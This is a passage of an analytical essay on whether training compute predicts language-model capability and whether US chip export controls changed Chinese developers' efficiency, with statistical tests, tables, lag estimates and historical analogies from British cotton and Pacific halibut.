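The best model in the first period was Llama 2 70B, at 30.2 per cent, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 84.6 per cent. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. Compute added 2.9 log-odds to the improvement, shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effect added 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3, for a total of about 2.5.

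The figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from a different calculation, which divides up each model's performance instead of the difference between models. It attributes 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares depend on an arbitrary starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published figures fit a starting point near 10¹⁸ operations. With a starting point of 10²², the same coefficients would give about 52 and 81 per cent.

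The change between the two models avoids this problem but depends on an outside estimate by LifeArchitect.ai of GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model effect shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5. The model's apparent inefficiency may therefore be partly due to an overestimate of its compute.

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and repeat the analysis without the website's figures, which leaves DeepSeek-V3 as the best model. Compute then contributes 1.5 of the 1.8 log-odds rise in score (the paper's table prints 2.5 for the rise). But they put V3's compute at 10^25.8 operations, about 19 times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ that follows from DeepSeek's technical report. Counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters, instead of the 37 billion it uses for each token, would explain most of the excess.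 With the lower compute figure and the same slope, compute would contribute only about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the improvement. This correction is rough, because the slope would also change if the other mixture-of-experts models had the same error, but it means the check offers little support for the main result.

### Which way the errors run

Several other features of the data also push the slope or the efficiency factors away from the quantities they are supposed to measure:

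| Problem | Slope | Efficiency factors |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors in estimated compute | Too low | Generally too large |
| All parameters counted in mixture-of-experts models | Too low if the largest models use this design most | Too low for developers that use it |
| Teachers' compute left out | Too low if small models have teachers more often | Too high for the students' developers |
| Post-training compute left out | Too high if developers with large pretraining runs also do more post-training | Too high for newer models |
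| Developers with more compute have better methods | Too high | Too low for those developers |
| Developers scale up only what worked in trials | Too high | Unclear |
| Developers release small models only if they do unusually well | Too low | Too high for those developers |
| Few closed models | Unknown | Very imprecise for their developers |
| Training aimed at the test | Unknown | Too high for newer models |
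| Scores near the test's real ceiling | Too low | Too low for frontier models |

Nobody has measured all of these, so the direction of the total error in the slope is unknown.

Developer effects remove lasting differences between companies, and with them part of the link between compute and better methods. They cannot remove differences that change over time, such as a company improving its data while its budget grows. Mertens and colleagues found a link in the opposite direction, with developers of larger models tending to have lower efficiency factors, but it was not statistically significant.

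The slope of a regression also depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that Google's PaLM-540B had too little training text for its size. Its lead over smaller models therefore understated what well-allocated compute could do, which made other improvements look equivalent to more compute than they were. A regression slope also understates the effect of well-allocated compute if the largest models in the sample are undertrained.

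The sample also contains less independent information than a count of 809 models implies, because many are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. 211 base models account for 770 of the leaderboard entries. Versions of one base model usually get the same compute figure, so the differences between them add no information about the effect of compute and are absorbed by the model effects. Only 16 models rely on LifeArchitect.ai, but they include important closed ones. OpenAI's efficiency factor is about 10, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to roughly 550 even if the slope is exactly right, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is more efficient than a small developer.

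Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the slope changed between periods and found no significant difference. The test could easily have missed a change, because the change would have had to be almost half the size of the slope for the test to detect it.

### Compute that went into other models

The clearest case of missing compute is Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Mertens and colleagues use it as the end point of an efficiency trend, as the smallest training run by a major developer to reach at least 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Google's Flan-UL2 needed 10^23.1 operations for a similar score, and Minitron needed 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction.

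However, Nvidia did not train Minitron from scratch. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, describe how they started with a model of 15.6 billion parameters, removed the least useful parts, and retrained what remained on 94 billion tokens with the original model as teacher. The parent had trained on 8 trillion tokens:

parent: 6 × (15.6 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³

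Minitron: 6 × (4.2 × 10⁹) × (94 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹

The regression counts only the second line, which is about a three-hundredth of the first. With the parent included, Minitron took six times as much compute as Flan-UL2. Attributing all of the parent's compute to one small model would be unfair, since Nvidia also used the parent itself and made an 8-billion-parameter version from it. Even so, a developer without a parent model could not reproduce the result with 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. When Muralidharan and colleagues gave a randomly initialised 8-billion-parameter model the same short retraining on about 1.8 billion tokens, its loss was 3.95, compared with 2.05 for the best pruned model.

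Microsoft's factor of about 60 makes it look more efficient than it was, because its Phi models trained on synthetic data and C ≈ 6ND leaves out the compute used to generate that text. Generation alone probably can't explain the whole factor. Generating the text would have to take about 60 times as much compute as the training, which would require a generator roughly 180 times the size of the student if the developer kept every token. The compute that trained the generator could explain much of the rest, and so could text that resembles exam questions, which raises scores without any uncounted compute. Mertens and colleagues define secret sauce to include high-quality data and teacher models, so their estimate correctly describes Microsoft's results. But a restricted developer could not expect the same gain without similar text or a similar generator.

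### Training aimed at the test

Developers can also train a model on the kind of question a benchmark uses without showing it the actual questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 30 million tokens for MMLU and 200 million for mathematics. The newer models' advantage disappeared, mainly because the older ones improved so much.

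Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 also had very different scores at equal compute before this fine-tuning and similar ones after it. Much of the newer models' apparent gain on MMLU was skill at multiple-choice tests. Their advantage vanished even without fine-tuning when the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of asking the model to pick a letter.

These results bear on the 7.5-fold shared progress that Mertens and colleagues report. All of it appears between their first period and their second, which began in October 2023. The period effect then barely changed, from 0.70 in the second period to 0.69 in the third. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 as their dividing line because developers' technical reports had begun to mention using instruction data in pretraining and choosing data for its effect on benchmark scores. The timing suggests that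 part of the 7.5-fold gain came from preparation for tests, though better general methods may have spread at the same time.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid comparing compute across developers. They collected benchmark scores for 77 pretrained models in 21 families, where a family is a set of related models of different sizes. A single combination of the scores explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three explained about 97 per cent. For each family f, they relate these capability measures S to compute by

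S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

Within a family, a regression on compute fits the main measure closely, with R² above 0.9. Both the slope θ_f and the intercept ν_f differ between families, while Mertens and colleagues allow only the intercept to differ between developers. If slopes really differ, one company's advantage over another must change with scale, which could explain why the factors for Microsoft and Nvidia are so unstable.

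Ruan and colleagues then predict performance on harder tasks from S instead of from compute. Using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, although OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute. A chip restriction could change θ_f and ν_f without affecting this second step. The method can therefore forecast how a model with known scores will do on other tasks, but not what scores a developer will reach after losing chips.

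*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best result that developers get from a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses about 7,000 models and fits an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of scores should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve is at 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro and three other tests, curves fitted to one period still described the next period's models, but the mathematics curve kept rising, mostly among models trained with a lot of compute.

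The stable MMLU-Pro curve is compatible with the 7.5-fold shared progress because the periods differ. Zhang and colleagues' first period runs to June 2024 and covers all the time in which Mertens and colleagues found progress. Neither study finds much change on MMLU-Pro between June 2024 and March 2025.

Zhang and colleagues count a curve as stable if the share of new models below it is within 2 points of 98 per cent. The test is lenient, since the share above the curve could double from 2 to 4 per cent and the curve would still count as stable. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

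A curve of the best results at each level of compute better estimates what a determined developer could achieve with few chips, which is what a government would want to know. The curve still depends on the teacher models, data and post-training available to the developers in the sample. If distilled models set the curve, it overestimates what a developer without access to a teacher model could achieve.

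### Variation that would identify an effect

The cleanest evidence would come from one developer training the same kind of model with different amounts of compute, while keeping the data and the rest of the training method fixed. Lourie and colleagues argue that, with the data fixed, the scaling law determines how much compute each capability requires. The developer would also need a consistent rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text, because Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes did not follow one curve when plotted against compute, even with the same training text.

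*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* approximates a controlled experiment by estimating its slope only from released models that share a training recipe. Ruan and colleagues use similar model families, but open families usually contain only three to five sizes. Controlled runs measure only the direct effect of compute, not how a developer would respond to losing chips.

Measuring that response requires an outside shock to chip supply, as Whitfill suggested. Suppose a shipping delay leaves a developer with a third of the compute it had planned, while a similar company gets its chips on time. If the first company's next model falls short of its expected score by 0.3 log-odds more than the second company's does, the effect of a tenfold difference in compute is 0.3/log₁₀ 3, or about 0.63 log-odds.

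The 0.63 figure would measure the total effect of the missing chips, not just the direct effect of training compute, because the delay would also lead the developer to run fewer experiments and generate less synthetic text. A short delay gives developers little time to find better methods, so its effect may differ from that of a lasting restriction. Export controls last longer, but developers can prepare for them by stockpiling chips. They also apply to selected countries, whose developers may already have been progressing differently.

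## Did the relationship break after the chip export controls?

There is too little public data to show whether the relationship between compute and capability changed for Chinese developers after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. Chinese models have stayed several months behind American ones, but that gap doesn't show whether the relationship changed. Suppose a restriction cuts a developer's compute tenfold. The slope of 12 in the earlier worked example predicts that its next model will score 12 points lower. If it does, the restriction has had a large effect, but the relationship is the same. A drop of only 7 points would mean that the relationship has changed and the restriction has had less effect.

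### Level and slope

Developers might get more capability than before from any given amount of compute, because their methods have become more efficient. That is a change in level. If each further increase in compute adds more or less than it used to, the slope has changed. To separate the two, let China be 1 for a Chinese developer and 0 for an American one, and let Post be 1 for models released after the restriction:

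K = β₀ + β₁·China + β₂·Post + δ·(China × Post) + [γ₀ + γ₁·China + γ₂·Post + φ·(China × Post)] × (log C − c) + error

β₁ and γ₁ allow for lasting differences between the countries, and β₂ and γ₂ for changes that affect both. For Chinese developers after the restriction, δ is the additional change in level and φ the additional change in slope. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, a δ of 3 points means that Chinese methods have become twice as efficient relative to American ones, because 10 × log 2 is about 3.

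The constant c is the logarithm of a reference amount of compute, and its value affects the estimated change in level whenever the slope changes. Suppose the Chinese slope falls from 12 to 7, the American slope stays the same, and the old and new Chinese lines cross at 10²⁴ operations. An analyst who sets c at 23 finds a gain of 5 points in level, while one who sets it at 25 finds a loss of 5. Anyone who claims that Chinese developers became more efficient therefore has to specify the amount of compute at which the claim applies.

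### Testing for a break

The simplest test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, requires a date chosen in advance. The analyst fits one line of capability against log compute to all Chinese models, then separate lines to those released before and after the date. If S is the sum of squared errors of each fit and n the number of models, the test statistic is

F = [(S_all − S_before − S_after) / 2] / [(S_before + S_after) / (n − 4)]

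The 2 is the number of coefficients in each line. With 40 models and an S of 500 for the single line and 400 for the two separate lines together, F is 4.5. Chance alone would produce an F above 3.26 only 5 per cent of the time, so the test detects a break.

An analyst who doesn't know the date of the break can use the Quandt-Andrews test, which calculates F for every possible date in the middle of the sample and takes the largest. Searching many dates makes a large F more likely by chance, so the threshold rises to about 5.9, and the F of 4.5 no longer counts as evidence of a break. The Bai-Perron method can find several breaks. It finds the dates that minimise the total squared error for one break, then two, and so on, and tests whether each extra break improves the fit enough to include it. Each segment needs enough models to fit its own line, which is difficult with only 40 models.

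None of these tests can check for a break at the October 2022 rule using the main public index of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because its data start in January 2023. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score. The models that Mertens and colleagues analysed also date only from October 2022 onward. Analysts can test later rules, but models come out long after their developers get the chips. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on H800s, which Nvidia had needed a licence to sell to China since October 2023. A rule's effect would probably be gradual, whereas the Chow test is designed to detect a sudden change.

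The slope test by Mertens and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, because it pooled developers from all countries.

### Comparing Chinese and American developers

Methods improve even without export controls, so a break in the Chinese trend alone would be weak evidence that the controls caused it. Difference-in-differences uses American developers as a comparison group to estimate how much Chinese efficiency would have improved without the controls. If Chinese efficiency rises fourfold while American efficiency doubles, the estimated effect of the controls is the remaining factor of two. This estimate is valid only if both would otherwise have improved by the same factor.

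Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used this design in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* to compare the finances of firms on the US Entity List with those of other Chinese firms. The government listed firms in different years, so they used a method designed for treatments that start at different times. For industries with few listed firms, they used permutation, which shuffles the "listed" label among firms many times and counts how often this produces an effect as large as the real one.

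A study's conclusion can depend on which outcome it measures. Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms shrank, while *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which also used a staggered design, found that listed firms spent more on research and filed more patents. Both results can be true. For AI developers, a restriction could likewise lower capability while increasing the effort they put into efficiency.

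Neither method transfers easily to the chip rules. The rules cover all of China, so no Chinese developer is left untreated. With three Chinese and three American developers, there are only 20 ways to assign the label "restricted", so even the most extreme result has a 5 per cent chance of arising at random. With five of each there are 252 ways, but shuffling the labels still can't separate the effect of the export controls from that of anything else that happened only in China, such as new subsidies.

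Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared China and the United States before and after major US policy events. They did not measure capability, but counted forks, the copies developers make of a software project to modify it. Around these events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards compression and more efficient fine-tuning and inference.

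This is reasonable evidence that Chinese developers and researchers turned towards methods that need less compute, as the argument from scarcity predicts. It doesn't show that their models gained more capability per operation. There was also a general boom in open language models in the same years, and Jin and colleagues describe the pattern only as consistent with an effect of the controls.

### What spoils the comparison

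The controls may have cut Chinese compute much less than their dates suggest. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy H800s, which matched the H100's full arithmetic speed. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, though he had no precise figures for the H800. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington research organisation CSIS, attributes DeepSeek's success partly to the US government's failures in implementing the early controls.

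Chinese companies continued to get chips in other ways. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that China legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024, and that a shell company illegally obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Chinese companies also smuggled chips and rented them in other Asian countries. But a chip in China isn't necessarily available to a leading developer, since press reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of the country's AI chips might be idle. Coding the restriction as 0 before a date and 1 after it leaves out both the continued supply and the idle chips.

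The US government has also loosened the restriction at times, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. By then, some of the pressure on chip supply came from Beijing. Brookings argues that Chinese authorities no longer consider US chip companies reliable and would not let developers use their chips even if the developers wanted to. A shortage in 2026 may therefore reflect Chinese policy as much as US policy.

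American developers are a poor control group because improvements spread between the countries. DeepSeek publishes its designs, and the American company Cursor built its coding model on a Chinese open model, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Suppose scarcity leads Chinese developers to double their efficiency, and American developers copy enough to improve theirs by a factor of 1.4. The comparison would then show a Chinese gain of only about 1.4, and if the Americans copied everything, it would show no gain. Distillation spreads improvements in the other direction by letting American compute raise Chinese scores, which makes Chinese methods look better than they are.

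In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the Substack writer scaling01 (2026) sees one clear change of trend in about five years, when reasoning models appeared in the third quarter of 2024, and a more doubtful one in November 2025, when agents improved. Because the first change falls in the middle of the period, a search for an unknown break date could easily pick it out, even though it may have nothing to do with chips.

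Comparing countries removes the effect of reasoning only if both adopted it to the same extent. If reasoning is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, as Epoch AI's central estimate suggested, and 70 per cent of Chinese models in the later period are reasoning models but only 40 per cent of American ones are, Chinese methods will appear to have become twice as efficient (10 to the power of 0.3) even if the controls had no effect.

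### How many models the test would need

Even without these problems, the test would need more models than exist. Mertens and colleagues found that one developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. In a normal distribution these percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation σ is log 41 / 2.56, or about 0.63 in log₁₀ compute. A twofold shift is only 0.30 on that scale. To compare two groups of independent models, the number needed in each is

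n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / shift² = 2 × 7.85 × 0.63² / 0.301² ≈ 69

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift. Difference-in-differences has four cells (Chinese and American models, before and after) and adds up the noise from all of them. The 2 becomes a 4, and each cell needs about 137 models, or nearly 550 in total. With fewer models, only large shifts are detectable:

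| Independent models per cell | Smallest shift with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13-fold |
| 20 | 6.2-fold |
| 40 | 3.6-fold |
| 79 | 2.5-fold |
| 137 | 2-fold |

An early DeepSeek design was about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as Llama 2. If export controls had led every Chinese developer to make a gain of that size, and no American developer had copied it, a study with 40 models per cell would have had only about an even chance of detecting it.

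Models from one developer share data, code and staff, so their results are not independent. If each developer contributes ten models to a cell, and any two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of models rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Each cell then needs about 507 models from about 51 developers, and far fewer developers than that train frontier models in either country. Better measurement would help more than waiting for new releases. If accurate compute figures and consistent tests halved the standard deviation, each cell would need a quarter as many models.

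A change in slope is even harder to detect. In the earlier worked example, the link between compute and efficiency, g, fell from 0.2 to −0.3. If the logarithm of compute had a standard deviation of 1 within each cell, detecting that change would take about 50 independent models per cell. But the large models that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai released in 2025 used very similar amounts of compute, all between 3.0 × 10²⁴ and 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations where Epoch AI gives an estimate. With a standard deviation of 0.1, which is generous for such a narrow range, detecting the change would take about 5,000 models per cell.

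### The record since 2023

A few of the models in the same data show why comparing individual models is tempting but unreliable:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
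| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 scored nearly 6 points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss with the same compute. This is weak evidence that Chinese developers have better methods, because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap and American developers differ even more from one another. xAI's Grok 3 used about five times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-5 but scored 11 points lower. The data lack compute estimates for most of the other leading American models of 2025, so the regression leaves most of them out.

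Because compute is often unknown, most comparisons measure how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago an American model first beat its score by more than one point. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so part of this range reflects release dates.

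The compute gap has probably changed slowly too. In April 2026, Epoch AI said the gap in training compute had grown, but "not dramatically so". The gap in total compute spending is larger. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

Chinese developers then released a series of strong models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) lists DeepSeek's V4 (preview, April), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June), Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max (preview, July) and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (August). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the model-testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Two months later, after new American releases, K3 ranked ninth.

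CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put V4 Pro eight months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a smaller lag from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose figure covers cyber tasks. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* raised the prospect of a larger one:

| Source | Chinese models | Lag in months |
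|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best on each day | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| scaling01, July 2026, preliminary ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026, Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
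| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Leading open models | up to 9 |

Both of scaling01's estimates are for the same model in the same week. The Intelligence Index gives much of its weight to coding and agent tasks, where K3 is strong. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 ranked first for building web pages but solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest FrontierMath problems. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the frontier at hacking.

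The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. On CAISI's own set, which included tests DeepSeek could not have trained on, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

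Two recent figures point in opposite directions. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model, and that the gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year. But LiveBench scores have a ceiling, so the gap should shrink as both countries' models approach it. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is a projection that takes into account tighter limits on rented chips and distillation. The article also reports Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Anthropic's best model and 47 for the best Chinese model, but these are not comparable with July's scores because Artificial Analysis had just changed its method.

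### What a steady lag can mean

Suppose the lag has in fact stayed near seven months. If capability depends on effective compute, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G each year, then

lag in months = 12 × log(gap in effective compute) / log G

With training compute growing fourfold a year and methods 2.8-fold, G is 11.2, and a fourfold gap in effective compute gives a lag of 6.9 months. Very different situations produce that gap:

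| Situation | US advantage in compute | Chinese advantage in efficiency | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls have little effect on training runs | 4-fold | None | 6.9 months |
| Controls bind, and better methods or distillation make up part of the loss | 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 6.9 months |

The relationship between compute and capability has broken only if Chinese developers have gained a new efficiency advantage that makes up for having less compute. This could have happened even if their capability lag stayed the same, because greater efficiency could have offset a growing compute gap. Epoch AI weakly favours the explanation that the overall compute gap, and therefore the capability gap, has changed little. It warns that it lacks good data on total compute, and that the best models are not always those with the most training compute.

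The gap in effective compute can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the leader's effective compute began to grow 30-fold a year, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 7.3-fold instead of fourfold.

The lag may also come from the time imitation takes, which depends less on chips. A follower has to see a new method, work out how to reproduce it and complete a training run, and Epoch AI estimates that the training run alone takes perhaps three months. If these steps together always take about seven months, the lag will stay near seven months over a wide range of compute gaps. Chips also take time to affect models, so a lag measured in 2025 partly reflects chips bought in 2023.

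The lag without controls is unknown and might have been much shorter. AI Frontiers concludes that the controls did not seriously slow the improvement of Chinese models, because the models' benchmark scores stayed close to American ones. For chipmaking, the article also considers what would have happened without the controls, and concludes that China's leading manufacturer might have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. It doesn't make that comparison for models. If Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up by 2025, a steady seven-month lag would mean that the controls had a large effect.

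## What happened when other inputs were restricted?

The chip controls are recent, but economists have studied some earlier restrictions on other inputs for decades. In the best-documented cases, people got more out of each unit of the restricted input. That can happen without any improvement in technology, so the lesson for AI depends on why it happened.

### Three ways to get more from each unit

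Suppose a government limits how much land a farmer can plant, as US farm programmes have done. Yield per acre can rise through three channels. In substitution, the farmer uses more labour and fertiliser per acre. New technology, such as better seed, increases the harvest from the same inputs. The quality of the counted unit can also improve, because a farmer who plants fewer acres will stop using the worst ones. As an illustration, let

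harvest = A × √(q × acres × other inputs)

A is the level of technology and q is the average quality of the planted land. With 100 acres, 100 units of other inputs, and A and q equal to 1, the harvest is 100 tonnes, or one tonne per acre. A limit then cuts the land to 64 acres:

| Response | Harvest (tonnes) | Yield per acre (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Same labour and fertiliser on less land | 80 | 1.25 |
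| 56 per cent more labour and fertiliser | 100 | 1.56 |
| Keep only the best land, 25 per cent better than average | 89 | 1.40 |
| Seed that raises any harvest by 25 per cent | 100 | 1.56 |

Even a farmer who buys nothing new gets 25 per cent more from each remaining acre. When an input has diminishing returns, cutting it raises the average output per unit. Compute also has diminishing returns, so a developer that loses chips will get more capability per operation even if its methods stay the same.

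Extra fertiliser and better seed lead to the same yield here, but only the better seed changes the technology. An analyst who sees only acres and harvests can't tell which one was used.

### British cotton, 1861 to 1865

In 1860 the United States supplied 77 per cent of Britain's raw cotton and India supplied 17 per cent. The American Civil War began in April 1861, and a naval blockade soon disrupted exports from the South. British textile output fell by as much as half. In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) used this shock to test whether a shortage changes what people invent.

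British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres and seeds that were hard to remove, so at first they got less yarn from each pound. Hanlon estimates that the mills wasted 22 per cent of Indian cotton by weight, compared with 9.6 per cent of other cotton. As Indian cotton rose from 7 per cent of the cotton they used in 1860 to 59 per cent in 1862, average waste rose from about 10.5 to 17 per cent.

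By 1866–68, waste from Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent, so each pound of it produced 5 to 8 per cent more yarn than in 1862. Waste from other cotton barely changed. These figures are rough because they depend on the assumption that the switch to Indian cotton caused the whole increase in waste up to 1862.

Patents suggest that new machines contributed to the improvement. Seeds and dirt were the main obstacles to using Indian cotton. Hanlon compared patents for three kinds of machine that removed them with patents for 19 other preparation and spinning technologies. During the war, patents for the three kinds roughly tripled relative to the others. When he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three technologies, almost none showed such a large increase. The three kinds had unusually few patents just before the war, which may exaggerate the increase.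 The increase also appears among patents whose owners paid a renewal fee, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

Early in the war, inventors patented simple improvements to carding machines, which clean and separate the fibres. Patents for cotton gins, which remove the seeds, peaked later, in 1863 and 1864. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer, had no record of making gins before the war but went through four designs in about four years.

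Inventors mostly worked on making Indian cotton more useful, not on using less American cotton. Hanlon explains this with a theory by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which a change in the relative supply of two inputs has two opposing effects on invention. When an input becomes more plentiful, machines that use it have a larger market. But goods made from the scarce input become more expensive, which makes machines for that input more valuable. The market-size effect is stronger if the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is above 1, meaning that a 1 per cent change in their relative price changes their relative use by more than 1 per cent.

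If the elasticity is above 2, the theory predicts that invention can raise an input's relative price even as the input becomes more plentiful. An earlier estimate for Indian and American cotton was 1.96. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at the start of the war but began to recover in October 1862. It returned to its pre-war level in 1863 and stayed there or higher for about a decade.

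Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their markets were too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. This comparison makes it more likely that new technology raised the price of Indian cotton, rather than some general change in the cotton market. It is less clear that the shortage directed invention in the way the theory describes. Hanlon acknowledges that machine makers may have learned by doing once they started to produce machines for Indian cotton.

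### Pacific halibut before individual quotas

In the Pacific halibut fishery, the restricted input was fishing time. A commission founded by Canada and the United States limited the total catch and closed the season when boats reached the limit. The fisheries scientist Bernard Skud records that the season in the Gulf of Alaska fell from 128 days in 1975 to 13 in 1981. *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018) reports that by the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing one another in a season of two or three days.

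The daily catch rose at least sevenfold between 1976 and 1983. In 1976 the whole fishery landed about 27 million pounds in a season of at least 96 days, or less than 0.3 million pounds a day. In 1983 boats in the largest Alaskan area alone landed 14 million pounds in seven days, or 2 million pounds a day.

Much of this increase came from substituting boats and equipment for time. The number of licensed vessels rose from 497 in 1975 to 1,204 in 1977 and 1,462 in 1981, and thousands of smaller boats didn't need a licence. Fishing lines were cheap, and many owners already had a boat for catching salmon. Hartley and Fina report in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas* that halibut brought in less than a quarter of these owners' fishing revenue between 1984 and 1990. They argue that a short season doesn't prove there were too many boats, because most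 of the boats were used for other work the rest of the year.

Better technology also contributed. In 1983 much of the US fleet switched from J-shaped hooks to circle hooks, which are better at holding a fish once it bites. NMFS's *Circle Hooks Outfish Traditional Halibut Hooks* describes two tests in which circle hooks caught 39 and 61 per cent more halibut by weight. The International Pacific Halibut Commission's *Annual Report 1983* (1984) adds that the advantage was greater where halibut were more densely packed. The gains from some improvements to AI algorithms also depend on the conditions in which people use them.

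Tuna boats had used circle hooks for years, and Native American fishermen used similar ones before 1900, so the hooks were not invented because of the short season. A race to catch fish gives owners a stronger reason to adopt better hooks, but these hooks would have been useful in a long season too.

After the changes, past catch rates were a poor guide for regulators, who had to set the length of each opening in advance. In 1983 southeastern Alaska was open for five days, as in 1982, and boats caught 6.2 million pounds, although the limit was 3.4 million. Across the whole fishery, the catch exceeded the limit by 25 per cent. IPHC also warned that the new hooks might leave an "irreconcilable jump" in its record of catch per unit of fishing effort, which it used to estimate the number of fish.

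It is hard to say how much of the growth in catching power the short seasons caused, because causation ran both ways. Homans, in *Modeling regulated open access resource use*, describes regulators who set the season according to the size of the fleet, and boat owners who enter according to the profits that the season allows. Other changes also mattered:

- Halibut became more plentiful after the mid-1970s.
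- New limits on salmon fishing and a collapse in crab stocks pushed boats into halibut fishing.
- Some owners started fishing for halibut because they expected future licences to go to those already doing it.

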